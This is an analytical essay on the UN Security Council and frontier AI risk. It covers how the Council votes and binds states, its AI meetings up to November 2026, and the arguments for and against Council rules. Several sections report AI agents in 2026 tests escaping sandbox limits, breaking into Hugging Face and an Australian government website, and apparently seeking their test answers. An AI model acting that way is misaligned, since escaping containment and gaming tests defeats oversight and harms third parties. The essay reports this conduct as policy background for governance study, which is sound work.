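# The UN Security Council and frontier AI risk: what the Council can do, and what states without a permanent seat can do

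## How the Security Council decides, and what it has done on AI

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen member states and, under the UN Charter of 1945, the main responsibility for international peace and security. It can impose sanctions, authorise the use of force and place legal duties on all 193 UN members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold the five permanent seats. Each of them can defeat a draft resolution on any matter of substance by voting against it, a power known as the veto. The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, elects the Council's other ten members for two-year terms.

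The Council held its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) in July 2023, and its first on the dangers of the most advanced systems in September 2026. It appeals to people who worry about those dangers because its decisions can bind every state at once, without each having to sign a treaty. But the United States and China, where most of the leading developers work, can both veto any such decision.

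### Frontier AI, misuse and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from a research centre at New York University, similarly defines it as the most advanced models currently available. A model that counts as frontier now may not a year later, so anyone drafting a legal text would have to replace the phrase with something measurable, such as the computing power used in training or the results of capability tests.

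Misuse and loss of control are two risks that recur in the Council's discussions of AI. Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave the Council the example of biological weapons, according to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or users in ways they cannot reliably stop. A year earlier, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, had raised both risks with the Council, along with a third, the concentration of economic, political or military power in few hands, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

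When people misuse AI, there is a human culprit, and the Council has long experience with terrorists and with states that seek forbidden weapons. If an AI system escapes human control, there may be no hostile party, only a company that failed to contain its own product. The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026) describes a Council built to deal with identifiable actors and conduct that can be attributed to them, and loss of control is a poor fit for such a body.

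Military AI is a separate subject, though it is often discussed in the same meetings as the other two. It concerns how armed forces choose to use AI, especially in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Most UN work on AI and security has been about military AI. A group of government experts on autonomous weapons has existed since 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A diplomat who tells the Council that AI threatens peace may therefore mean autonomous drones rather than frontier models.

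The permanent members have very different stakes in frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American companies, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are Chinese. France has Mistral AI, a much smaller firm. Google DeepMind is based in London, which gives Britain some influence over frontier work, but its parent company is American. Russian firms such as Sber and Yandex train language models but have not competed at the frontier. Private investment gives a rough measure of the gaps. Stanford University's AI Index put it at $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom in 2024. Those figures leave out state funding and what large companies spend from their own revenue, so they are a poor guide to China's effort in particular. They are still consistent with what Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the Council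 in September 2025, which was that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models.

### Who sits on the Council

The ten elected seats belong to regional groups: three to Africa, two to Asia and the Pacific, two to Latin America and the Caribbean, two to Western Europe and other states, and one to Eastern Europe. Terms are staggered, so the General Assembly fills five seats a year by secret ballot, according to the United Nations' *Five countries elected to serve on UN Security Council* (2025). A departing member cannot stand for immediate re-election.

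A candidate needs the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting, even if it runs unopposed. If all 193 members vote, that means 129 votes, the figure in News On AIR's *Five countries elected non-permanent members of UN Security Council* (2026). The threshold can force further rounds of voting. In the election of 3 June 2026, Kyrgyzstan needed three further rounds to beat the Philippines, winning with 142 votes, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Elects Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, Zimbabwe* (2026). Portugal (134 votes) and Austria (131) won the two Western seats ahead of Germany (104), while Zimbabwe (182) and Trinidad and Tobago (181) ran unopposed.

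| Regional group | Term ends 31 December 2026 | Successor from 1 January 2027 | Term ends 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Somalia | Zimbabwe | Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia |
| Asia-Pacific | Pakistan | Kyrgyzstan | Bahrain |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Panama | Trinidad and Tobago | Colombia |
| Western Europe and others | Denmark, Greece | Austria, Portugal | none |
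| Eastern Europe | none | none | Latvia |

None of the elected members in either year is home to a leading frontier developer. The turnover also makes long projects harder. An elected member that wants the Council to take up AI has two years to learn the procedure, find allies and get a text adopted, and half of the elected members change halfway through its term.

### How a vote works

Under Article 27 of the Charter, each Council member has one vote. Procedural proposals pass with any nine votes. All other proposals need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, such a proposal passes if at least nine members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it. A permanent member's abstention does not block it, though it would if the Charter's words were taken literally. The Council settled on this reading in its early years, and the International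 Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, accepted it in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia.

A draft resolution can pass with nine votes even if permanent members abstain, as long as none of them votes against it. If all five vote in favour, the draft needs only four elected members. If the United States and China both abstain, the votes of France, Britain and seven elected members would be enough, provided that Russia did not vote against. In principle, nine elected members could adopt a resolution while all five permanent members abstained, though this is hard to imagine on any important subject. A draft on frontier AI therefore depends on whether the United States and China would tolerate it, which is easier to secure than their support.

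The nine-vote minimum also lets seven elected members, acting together, block a draft that all five permanent members support. Whether the seven vote against it, abstain or are absent, at most eight votes remain and the draft fails. If the United States and China agreed on a text about AI, they would still need seven more votes, at least four of them from elected members.

The veto does not apply to procedural votes, which include decisions to put an item on the agenda and to invite an outside speaker. If nine members want a meeting on AI, neither the United States nor China can prevent it by voting no. However, members can disagree about whether a question is procedural, and the great powers declared in 1945 that the veto also applied to deciding this. They sometimes used this "double veto" in the Council's first years.

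Article 27 also requires a member that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully under Chapter VI of the Charter. The duty does not extend to Chapter VII, under which the Council can impose sanctions and other compulsory measures, and members have seldom observed it even where it applies. A Council member that hosts a frontier AI developer could therefore vote on binding measures directed at itself and, if it is a permanent member, veto them.

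### Why the Council can bind states

Three other articles of the Charter give the Council's decisions their weight. Under Article 24, UN members give the Council primary responsibility for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they agree to accept and carry out its decisions. Under Article 103, their obligations under the Charter prevail over any conflicting obligations under other treaties.

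Under these articles, a binding Council decision applies to every UN member, including the 178 that had no vote on it and any Council member that voted against it and lost. It needs no ratification, whereas a treaty binds only the states that join it. If a state had promised in a trade agreement not to restrict exports of a certain kind of computer chip, and the Council then ordered all states to restrict them, the order would take precedence.

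The General Assembly has no comparable power over states. Its resolutions on peace and security are recommendations, however large the majority. The Assembly does bind members on the UN's own affairs, such as what each must pay into the budget, and judgments of the International Court of Justice bind the states that are parties to a case. Reuters (2026) described the Council as the only UN body that can make legally binding decisions, which is fair as shorthand but overlooks these exceptions.

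### What the Council can produce

Much of what is done in the Council's name has no legal force, and news coverage tends to blur the differences between the forms this activity takes. The forms below are listed in order of increasing weight.

The lowest-ranking format is the Arria-formula meeting, named after Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador who started the practice in 1992. One or more Council members invite colleagues and outside experts to talk. It is not a formal Council meeting and produces no decision. The informal interactive dialogue is similar, but it is usually private and the Council's president chairs it.

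A formal meeting comes next. It takes place under an item on the Council's agenda, and the UN publishes a verbatim record. In a briefing, invited experts and Council members do most of the talking. States outside the Council can also speak in an open debate. The meeting itself creates no obligations, but the Center on International Cooperation argues that when governments repeat an idea such as "meaningful human control" across debates, resolutions and reports, they help to build customary international law, which arises when states follow a practice and regard it as legally required. That is plausible for principles that nearly every government endorses, but a custom is unlikely to form on frontier AI because the governments that matter most have used the Council to contradict each other.

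The president of the Security Council issues both press statements and presidential statements, and both normally require the agreement of all fifteen members. A press statement is made in the name of the members. For example, the text in the United Nations' *Security Council Press Statement on Terrorist Attacks in Mali* (2026), issued in May 2026 by China's ambassador as president, opens with what "the members of the Security Council" condemn. A presidential statement is made in the name of the Council itself, adopted at a formal meeting and published as a numbered official document, such as the terrorism text S/PRST/2025/2 in the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Presidential Statement* (2025). It therefore ranks higher, as the settled view of the institution, although neither form is normally binding.

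A single elected member can block a presidential statement, but not a resolution, because presidential statements require unanimity. The consent needed for a statement is therefore sometimes harder to get, even though a statement is the weaker instrument.

Council members formally vote on resolutions. Whether a resolution is binding depends mostly on its verbs. If the Council "decides" that states shall do something, Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges them to do it. If it "calls upon" or "encourages" them to act, it is usually making a recommendation. In its Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice held that decisions can be binding even if they are not made under Chapter VII, and that one has to examine the language of each resolution to see whether the Council meant it to bind.

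The Council's strongest instrument is a resolution under Chapter VII. To adopt one, the Council first determines under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force, such as sanctions, under Article 41, or authorise military action under Article 42. Most Chapter VII resolutions concern one country or conflict, but a few have imposed general duties on all states. The best-known example is Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The resolution also created the Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee.

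### What one member can do alone

The Council's presidency rotates monthly among permanent and elected members alike, in the English alphabetical order of their names. Each elected member can therefore expect to hold it at least once during its two-year term, and sometimes twice.

The president plans the month's programme of work and presents it to the press, as the French ambassador Jérôme Bonnafont did for September 2026 in the United Nations' *Press Conference* (2026). Most presidents also hold one event on a theme they choose. They pick the title, write a concept note with questions for the other members to answer, propose outside speakers, and decide whether to have a minister or head of government chair it. Other members could object, and a procedural vote would then settle the matter, but they rarely do because each will want the same courtesy during its own presidency. The president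 doesn't need a new agenda item, because the Council's standing item "Maintenance of international peace and security" is broad enough for almost any theme.

South Korea's presidency shows how far a state without a veto can go with these powers. It chose AI as the topic of its main event in September 2025, which its president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired. In its concept note, South Korea asked which risks from the misuse of AI were most immediate and how the Council could address them with its existing tools and mandates, according to *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preview by Security Council Report, an independent organisation in New York that follows the Council's work. South Korea put this question to every government that spoke, but could not make any of them answer it. It also needed the agreement of the other fourteen members to issue a text in the Council's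 name.

If the alphabetical order holds, the United States will have the presidency in May 2027 and China in September 2027, when heads of government come to New York for the General Assembly. Either could then design its own AI event or leave AI out of its programme.

### The record on AI

The table below lists the main events in the Council's dealings with AI up to late November 2026. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers those up to April 2025, and press accounts and the Center on International Cooperation cover the later ones. "No agreed text" means that neither the Council's published documents nor accounts of the meeting point to one.

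| Date | Convenor | Format and subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Formal high-level briefing on the opportunities and risks of AI | Meeting record; no agreed text |
| December 2023 | Albania and United Arab Emirates | Arria-formula meeting on AI, hate speech and disinformation | None |
| 21 October 2024 | Switzerland | Formal meeting on scientific advances | Presidential statement S/PRST/2024/6 |
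| 19 December 2024 | United States | Formal high-level briefing on AI | Meeting record; no agreed text |
| 4 April 2025 | Greece, France and South Korea | Arria-formula meeting on safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI | None |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | High-level open debate on AI | Meeting record; no agreed text |
| 2 September 2026 | Under France's presidency | Informal interactive dialogue on AI in conflict prevention and resolution | None |
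| 11 September 2026 | France | Formal meeting on terrorism, 25 years after the attacks on the United States | Presidential statement covering new technologies |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Ministerial-level briefing on frontier AI risk | No agreed text |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | High-level open debate on conflict resolution and technological change | No agreed text |

Elected members helped organise at least half of these events, a fair indication of how useful the presidency and the Arria formula are to them. Foreign secretary James Cleverly chaired the first meeting for Britain, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, and foreign ministers, presidents and chief executives have attended since. Despite this senior attendance, ten events over more than three years have led to only two agreed texts, neither of them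 mainly about AI.

The earlier text came from Switzerland in October 2024, at the end of a meeting that covered topics from AI to neurotechnology, according to Shafaqna's *UNSC delved into impacts of rapid technological advancements on international peace-security*. In it, the Council recognises that science and technology can further the UN's aims, and commits itself to considering scientific advances more systematically, especially where they affect peace and security. The text contains no requests or requirements for states that develop AI, and Security Council Report's account of it does not mention frontier models. Later Council presidents can still cite it to show that the whole Council, including the United States and China, has accepted new technology as a proper subject for discussion.

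The later text, from 11 September 2026, was probably a presidential statement, though accounts differ. Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) and the Greek news site Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) both called it one. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a republished UN News item from the same day, said that members were about to adopt a presidential statement after reportedly tense talks, partly over the language on new technology. The Siasat Daily (2026), an Indian newspaper, called the text a press statement and quoted a passage in which the Council undertakes to counter terrorist use of several technologies, including AI.

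It is less clear whether the document names AI. Xinhua and Newsbeast both summarise its technology passages in some detail, and they mention the internet, drones and, in Newsbeast's case, cryptocurrencies, but not AI. The Siasat Daily's wording about terrorists exploiting AI is loose for a negotiated document and may come from remarks at the meeting. Even if the document contains this passage, it covers only one form of misuse, and not the conduct of developers or the danger of losing control of a model.

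AI had already been reaching the Council through its counter-terrorism work. A month before, at the regular briefing on Islamic State, the United Nations (2026) recorded a warning that terrorist groups were exploiting advances in AI. Counter-terrorism is the one area in which all five permanent members readily agree on texts, so it is natural that AI came up there first. But even there, the Council's fifteen members had tense talks over how to describe terrorists' use of new technology, so a text about American and Chinese companies would be far harder to agree on.

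According to the Center on International Cooperation, the meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first at which the Council dealt specifically with safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. France convened it after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and into outside computer systems. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. Bengio spoke as co-chair of the UN's new scientific panel on AI, and Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also spoke. The executives asked for international standards, and the two leading AI powers took opposite sides. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the United States opposed any global regulatory body, while China called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. No account of the meeting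 mentions a negotiated text.

Two months later the subject had shifted again. Latvia's debate of 24 November, announced in WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026), was about AI and uncrewed systems in armed conflict and their use in early warning, mediation and peacekeeping. Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, chaired it. According to *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026), in the Vietnamese newspaper Huế Ngày Nay, representatives of 85 states and six international bodies took part, and the speakers included the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross and a vice-president of Microsoft. Delegates worried about disinformation, the spread of conflicts and harm to civilians, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam ready to join UN member states in responsible use* (2026). India's ambassador raised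 misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). Loss of control over frontier models, the new element in September, does not appear in these reports.

This return to older subjects is typical of the series. The December 2023 meeting was about disinformation. In April 2025 several members discussed how AI could help the Council's own work, for example by giving peacekeeping missions better early warning. The dialogue on 2 September 2026 was also about practical applications. These subjects are worthwhile, and the Center on International Cooperation suggests they are also less contested, since permanent members that are building military AI will resist attempts to regulate it. Of the ten events in the table, only one was mainly about the risks of frontier AI.

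The sources reviewed here contain no mention of a Security Council resolution devoted to AI. Security Council Report's list of Council documents on AI, as of late August 2025, consists of the Swiss presidential statement and two meeting records. The Center on International Cooperation, writing in September 2026, mentioned debates and statements but no resolution, and the reports on the two later meetings do not mention one either. The absence of any mention is fairly strong evidence that no such resolution exists, because the first one would have been widely reported. A resolution on another subject may still refer to AI in passing.

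The Council has no committee, working group or panel of experts for AI. The Center judges that creating a dedicated body or a new agenda item would require more agreement among the permanent members than exists at present. Without either, the Council discusses AI when a president chooses the subject or when it arises under another agenda item, and nobody is responsible for following up on the previous discussion.

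## The case for Council action

Several governments and experts want the Council to do more about frontier AI than debate it whenever the Council's president chooses the subject. France convened the September 2026 meeting, and Britain spoke strongly in favour of acting. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had been pressing the Council on AI since 2023. Among the experts, Bengio, Amodei and Altman warned of the dangers. Together, they argue that no state can contain frontier AI alone because its harms cross borders, that the companies building it say they cannot manage it alone either, and that only the Council can bind every state quickly. The speakers said much more about the danger than about why the Council in particular should deal with it.

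### Harm across borders

In a later essay, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), the French foreign minister, Barrot, explained why France had called the meeting, starting with the accidents of that summer. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. The agents got past the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform where developers share AI models. Barrot writes that they were looking for the answers to their test. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' systems during similar tests.

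Barrot concludes that AI models can act outside the limits their designers set and are therefore a real threat. He adds that governments know only about the incidents reported to them, and that it would be naive to assume there were no others.

A clearer example of cross-border harm emerged on the day of the meeting. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed public and non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The site held statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. OpenAI is an American company, and Australia had no authority over its safeguards.

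Bengio and Amodei both told the Council that no state could contain such risks alone. That is plainly true of Australia, which cannot inspect a laboratory in California or order it to stop a test. It is less obviously true of the United States, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both American and an American law could have covered every incident that Barrot describes. The claim holds for the United States only if developers elsewhere can build equally dangerous systems. There is some evidence that Chinese systems are not far behind. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American models.

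### The companies' own warnings

Executives had been telling the Council for three years that it should not rely on them. At its first AI meeting, in July 2023, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the few companies leading the field could not be trusted to guarantee the safety of systems that nobody yet understood (Lederer, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*, 2023). In 2026, Amodei described the risks as "bigger than any one company" (dpa-AFX, 2026). Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments accountable to their people had to shape those decisions. He also warned that humans could lose control of the future to AI (Infobae, *Las empresas de inteligencia artificial aseguraron ante la ONU que necesitan supervisión*, 2026).

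Britain based its statement on these admissions. The foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the technology's own founders feared the harm it could do, and that governments could not leave their first duty, protecting their people, to private companies (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He ended by saying that nobody could later claim not to have been warned. When a company calls its own product dangerous, governments have a good reason to look into it, but that reason applies to a national parliament as much as to the Security Council.

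### Why the Council

The speakers were vaguest about why the Council should act. Amodei said misuse and loss of control were serious enough to be important questions for the Council. Miliband said the Council existed to deal with the greatest collective challenges of the age. A year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*, Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis of Greece, which held an elected seat, asked the Council to govern AI as it had once met the challenges of nuclear weapons and peacekeeping. These are reasons for the Council to care about AI, but they do not explain what it could do that other bodies could not.

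The strongest argument for Council action is that the Council can bind every state at once. Governments usually need years to negotiate a treaty, and a developer that disliked its rules could move to a country that had not joined. A government that hoped to attract developers would therefore have a reason to stay out. A binding Council decision would leave developers no such country to move to, provided that states enforced it. The Council can also act within weeks, as it did on terrorism in 2001, which matters a great deal if capabilities are advancing as fast as Bengio and Amodei believe. This argument assumes that the Charter allows such a decision and that no permanent member vetoes it.

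In July 2023, Secretary-General Guterres reminded the Council that AI's creators had warned of catastrophic and even existential risks, and said that failing to act would be a dereliction of duty to present and future generations. According to the UN text of the speech, he called for a universal approach and pointed to the UN's history of writing treaties and founding new bodies in response to new technologies. In December 2024, he told the Council that AI was outpacing governments' ability to govern it, and that its integration with nuclear weapons was particularly alarming (Guterres, in *Secretary-General Tells Security Council That ‘AI’ Must Never Equal ‘Advancing Inequality’*).

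By September 2025 Guterres had four priorities for the Council, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025): human control over the use of force, coherent global rules, reliable information during conflicts, and help for countries that lack AI expertise and computing power. The only deadline he set was 2026, for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. His requests therefore mostly concerned military AI. When he spoke of new institutions, he praised the scientific panel and the yearly dialogue that the General Assembly had just created. His statements strongly support putting AI on the Council's agenda, but he has generally looked to other bodies to write the rules.

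### Misuse and loss of control need different remedies

France and its allies combine two arguments that call for different kinds of action. One, about misuse, is that a capable model can cheaply supply some of the expertise an attacker needs to break into a power grid or make a biological or chemical weapon. Bengio told the Council in 2025 that AI was already making cyberattacks easier and could lower the barriers to chemical and biological weapons. At the same meeting, Britain warned that such weapons could come within easy reach of malign actors, according to the UK government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*.

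To prevent misuse, governments have to keep dangerous help from AI away from anyone who might want it, in any country. One country with weak rules can put all the others at risk, so a duty on every state makes sense. But Guterres pointed out in 2023 that some powerful models were already widely available to the public. If people have downloaded a model to their own computers, no government can recall it, and a Council decision would come too late for that model.

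The loss-of-control argument is about the developers themselves. Bengio told the Council in 2025 that scientists did not know how to design AI that would always follow instructions. If systems surpassed humans without reliable safeguards, he said, people might irreversibly lose control of them, and governments should plan for this even if the probability was small. The remedy is for developers to test their models, contain them and, if necessary, stop developing them. Rules in the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, would cover most of the danger, and rules in the other 191 UN members would at first do little more than stop developers from moving there.

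The Council's power to bind every state is therefore most useful against misuse. But France called the meeting because of incidents in which AI agents acted against instructions, and the states that matter most for that danger hold vetoes.

The incidents are well attested. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, and replied that independent experts had validated the evidence. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he says that the agents' actions would have been crimes if a human had committed them. But the agents broke out while working on tests that people had given them, and Hugging Face defended itself successfully. The incidents are good evidence that current safeguards fail, and weaker evidence that humans will permanently lose control of AI.

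### What each speaker asked for

The table lists the requests made on 23 September 2026. Xinhua gives the fullest account of the four briefers' requests, but Bengio's licensing proposal comes from *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News reports the French request.

| Speaker | Requests |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Narrow agreements that every state can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; evaluation and verification systems, so that states can assess frontier models and check that others keep their commitments; common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control; notification of incidents that matter for global security |
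| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks; fast and accurate reporting and classification of incidents; secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share vulnerabilities and threats |
| Yoshua Bengio (UN scientific panel) | Licences for frontier AI, on the model of nuclear power; a common definition of an AI incident; a shared reporting mechanism; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
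| Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) | Stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents; mandatory sharing of full agent traces; wider use of open-source AI |
| United Kingdom | Rigorous testing, with a system of assurance around model development; government visibility into what companies are doing; stronger defences against AI-enabled incidents |
| France | An international framework to regulate the technology |

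None of these requests strictly requires the Security Council, though it could strengthen some of them. Testing standards need it least, because national institutes and technical bodies can write them. Miliband said Britain's AI Security Institute already worked closely with the United States and the leading laboratories. Altman called his approach pragmatic and also wanted a way to verify that safeguards work, according to KultureGeek's *IA : les patrons d'OpenAI et Anthropic appellent à une coopération à l'ONU*. Britain's request for resilience mainly requires each country to protect its own networks, infrastructure and banks.

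Incident reporting has the widest support, since all four briefers asked for some version of it. Bengio's common definition would have to come first. If one country counts every escape from a test environment and another counts only attacks that cause damage, their reports will be hard to compare. Two states can start such a system by themselves. The United States and China had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that reached the level of national security, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. A system between those two would leave out countries such as Australia. The Council could oblige every government to report serious incidents, which would matter most when a government wants to hide one.

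Delangue went further than the others on disclosure, asking companies to share agent traces, which record what an agent did at each step. Outside experts could use them to work out how an attack happened, and a host state could pass a law requiring companies to share them. His other request, for more open-source AI, mostly depends on developers' own choices. It is also hard to reconcile with Bengio's licences, because a regulator can withdraw a company's permission to run a model but cannot easily stop people from running it once thousands have copies. Delangue also disagreed with the tone of the other briefings. He thought the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, and that fear was a poor basis for decisions.

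Under a licensing system, a developer would have to satisfy a regulator before it could train or release a frontier model. In nuclear power, which Bengio used as his comparison, national regulators issue the licences and the International Atomic Energy Agency sets safety standards. Governments could organise AI licences in the same way without a Council vote. The Council could add a requirement that every state have a licensing system, so that companies could not avoid licensing by moving to another country.

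Amodei's proposed ban on AI-designed biological weapons is the request best suited to the Council, but it would change the law least. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any method and requires them to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. It has no inspection system. A Council decision could impose a specific duty about AI models on every state at once, but governments would still need a way to check compliance. Bengio told the Council in 2025 that states that did not trust each other would need new verification technology, in software and hardware, before they could rely on AI agreements.

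Lautier reports a bolder proposal in *OpenAI et Anthropic demandent à l'ONU d'encadrer l'IA, Washington refuse*, on a French technology site. Amodei, he writes, also suggested a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, inspired by the arms treaties of the Cold War. The more detailed agency reports do not mention this, so it is uncertain how firmly he put it to the Council. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their main treaties on nuclear arsenals directly with each other, so the comparison supports the case for talks between Washington and Beijing rather than for a Council resolution.

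### Objections to the case

Altman and Amodei run companies that any new rules would govern, so they have an interest in which rules governments choose. OpenAI and Anthropic already employ people to test models and investigate incidents, and rules requiring that work would be harder for a smaller rival to meet. A ban on AI-designed biological weapons would have little effect on either company's business. Delangue's platform benefits when developers release open models. Bengio has less of a commercial stake, though he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on the kind of safe-by-design AI he asked governments to promote.

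These interests justify examining the proposals closely, but not dismissing them. Statements that could cost the speaker money deserve more weight. Altman, for example, said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. A regulator that enforced this standard strictly could delay OpenAI's own products.

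A second objection comes from Bengio himself. Companies often defend their pace by saying they are trapped in a race, because a firm that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. Bengio told governments not to accept this. He said the race was "not a law of nature" but the result of choices the companies had made, and that they could slow down if they wanted to. Amodei partly conceded the point when he promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe. Lautier was unimpressed and wrote that the two executives were demanding limits they could be the first to impose on themselves.

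Anthropic can delay its own models but not those of OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory, which is presumably what Amodei meant by risks too big for one company. Common rules would solve that problem, and Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Bengio wanted binding international frameworks for this reason. But if a handful of mostly American companies are choosing to race, the American government could stop much of that race through its own laws. The Council becomes important only when countries are racing each other and none will slow down unless the others do.

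The most serious weakness in the case for Council action is that hardly anyone asked the Council to use its distinctive power to bind states. Most requests were addressed to governments in general. Miliband said that Britain would put AI at the heart of its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and spoke of working towards a single set of global principles and standards. Barrot describes the meeting as the first stage of an international effort that will take time, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that the Council is the right body because it is fast. dpa-AFX presents Amodei's proposals as suggestions for the Council, but he wanted agreements that every state could support, and if all states agree, they do not need the Council to bind them. Even Bengio's binding frameworks could take the form of a treaty.

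Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, responded the next day in a statement (Aguirre 2026). He welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

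## The case against global rules made by the Council: the United States, Russia and China

The United States, Russia and China have different reservations about AI rules made by the Security Council. The US government opposes regulation by any international body. Russia accepts talks, provided that governments agree by consensus and each state sets its own controls. China says it wants the UN to lead on AI, and complains that a few powerful countries are trying to write the rules for everyone else.

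### The United States

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has put the American case to the Council twice. In September 2025 he rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, 2025). A year later he said that talks at the UN "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" (Anews, *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence*, 2026). The day before the second speech, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his government would encourage AI, "not rein it in" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

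Kratsios's main argument to the Council in 2026, as quoted in The Indian Express, was that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand." He wanted the UN to help states share best practices and build their own capacity instead. The argument has considerable merit. Researchers still disagree about how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and any legal threshold would soon go out of date. A Council decision with no end date would also be harder to correct than a national law, because it stays in force until the Council votes to end it, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Kratsios does not seem to have made this point, but it is probably the best reason for the Council not to make detailed technical rules.

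His other argument was that regulation would slow a technology that people need. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he said that countries that adopt AI and "responsible companies that build it" would secure a prosperous future, not a global regulator. Trump also cited the rivalry with China. In his General Assembly speech, he proposed renaming AI "superintelligence", said that whoever won the race for it would win outright, and claimed that the United States led China "by a lot".

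Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that American laboratories must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Rules that slowed American and Chinese developers equally would preserve that advantage, so the argument from rivalry also assumes that the rules would slow American developers more. Courts, journalists and former employees watch American companies, so inspectors would probably find it easier to catch them breaking a rule than to catch a laboratory in China. An American official who believes this will expect a binding rule to restrain only the United States.

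Kratsios's argument about knowledge also applies to national regulation, because members of Congress understand the inside of a frontier model no better than UN diplomats do. He could reply that governments would learn more from many national experiments than from one worldwide rule, and that a mistake in one country does less damage. That reply is reasonable for rules on how to build or test a model, but weak for incident reporting, which governments want precisely because they know too little.

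Kratsios also told the other governments that Americans' elected representatives would regulate for Americans, and that those governments should do the same for their own people. He said Washington had already worked with frontier laboratories on testing new models, set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities, and clarified how existing law applies to harmful uses. But Trump has argued that the country needs no new AI-specific regulation. Leaving each government to regulate for its own people also does little for countries such as Australia, whose laws do not reach American laboratories.

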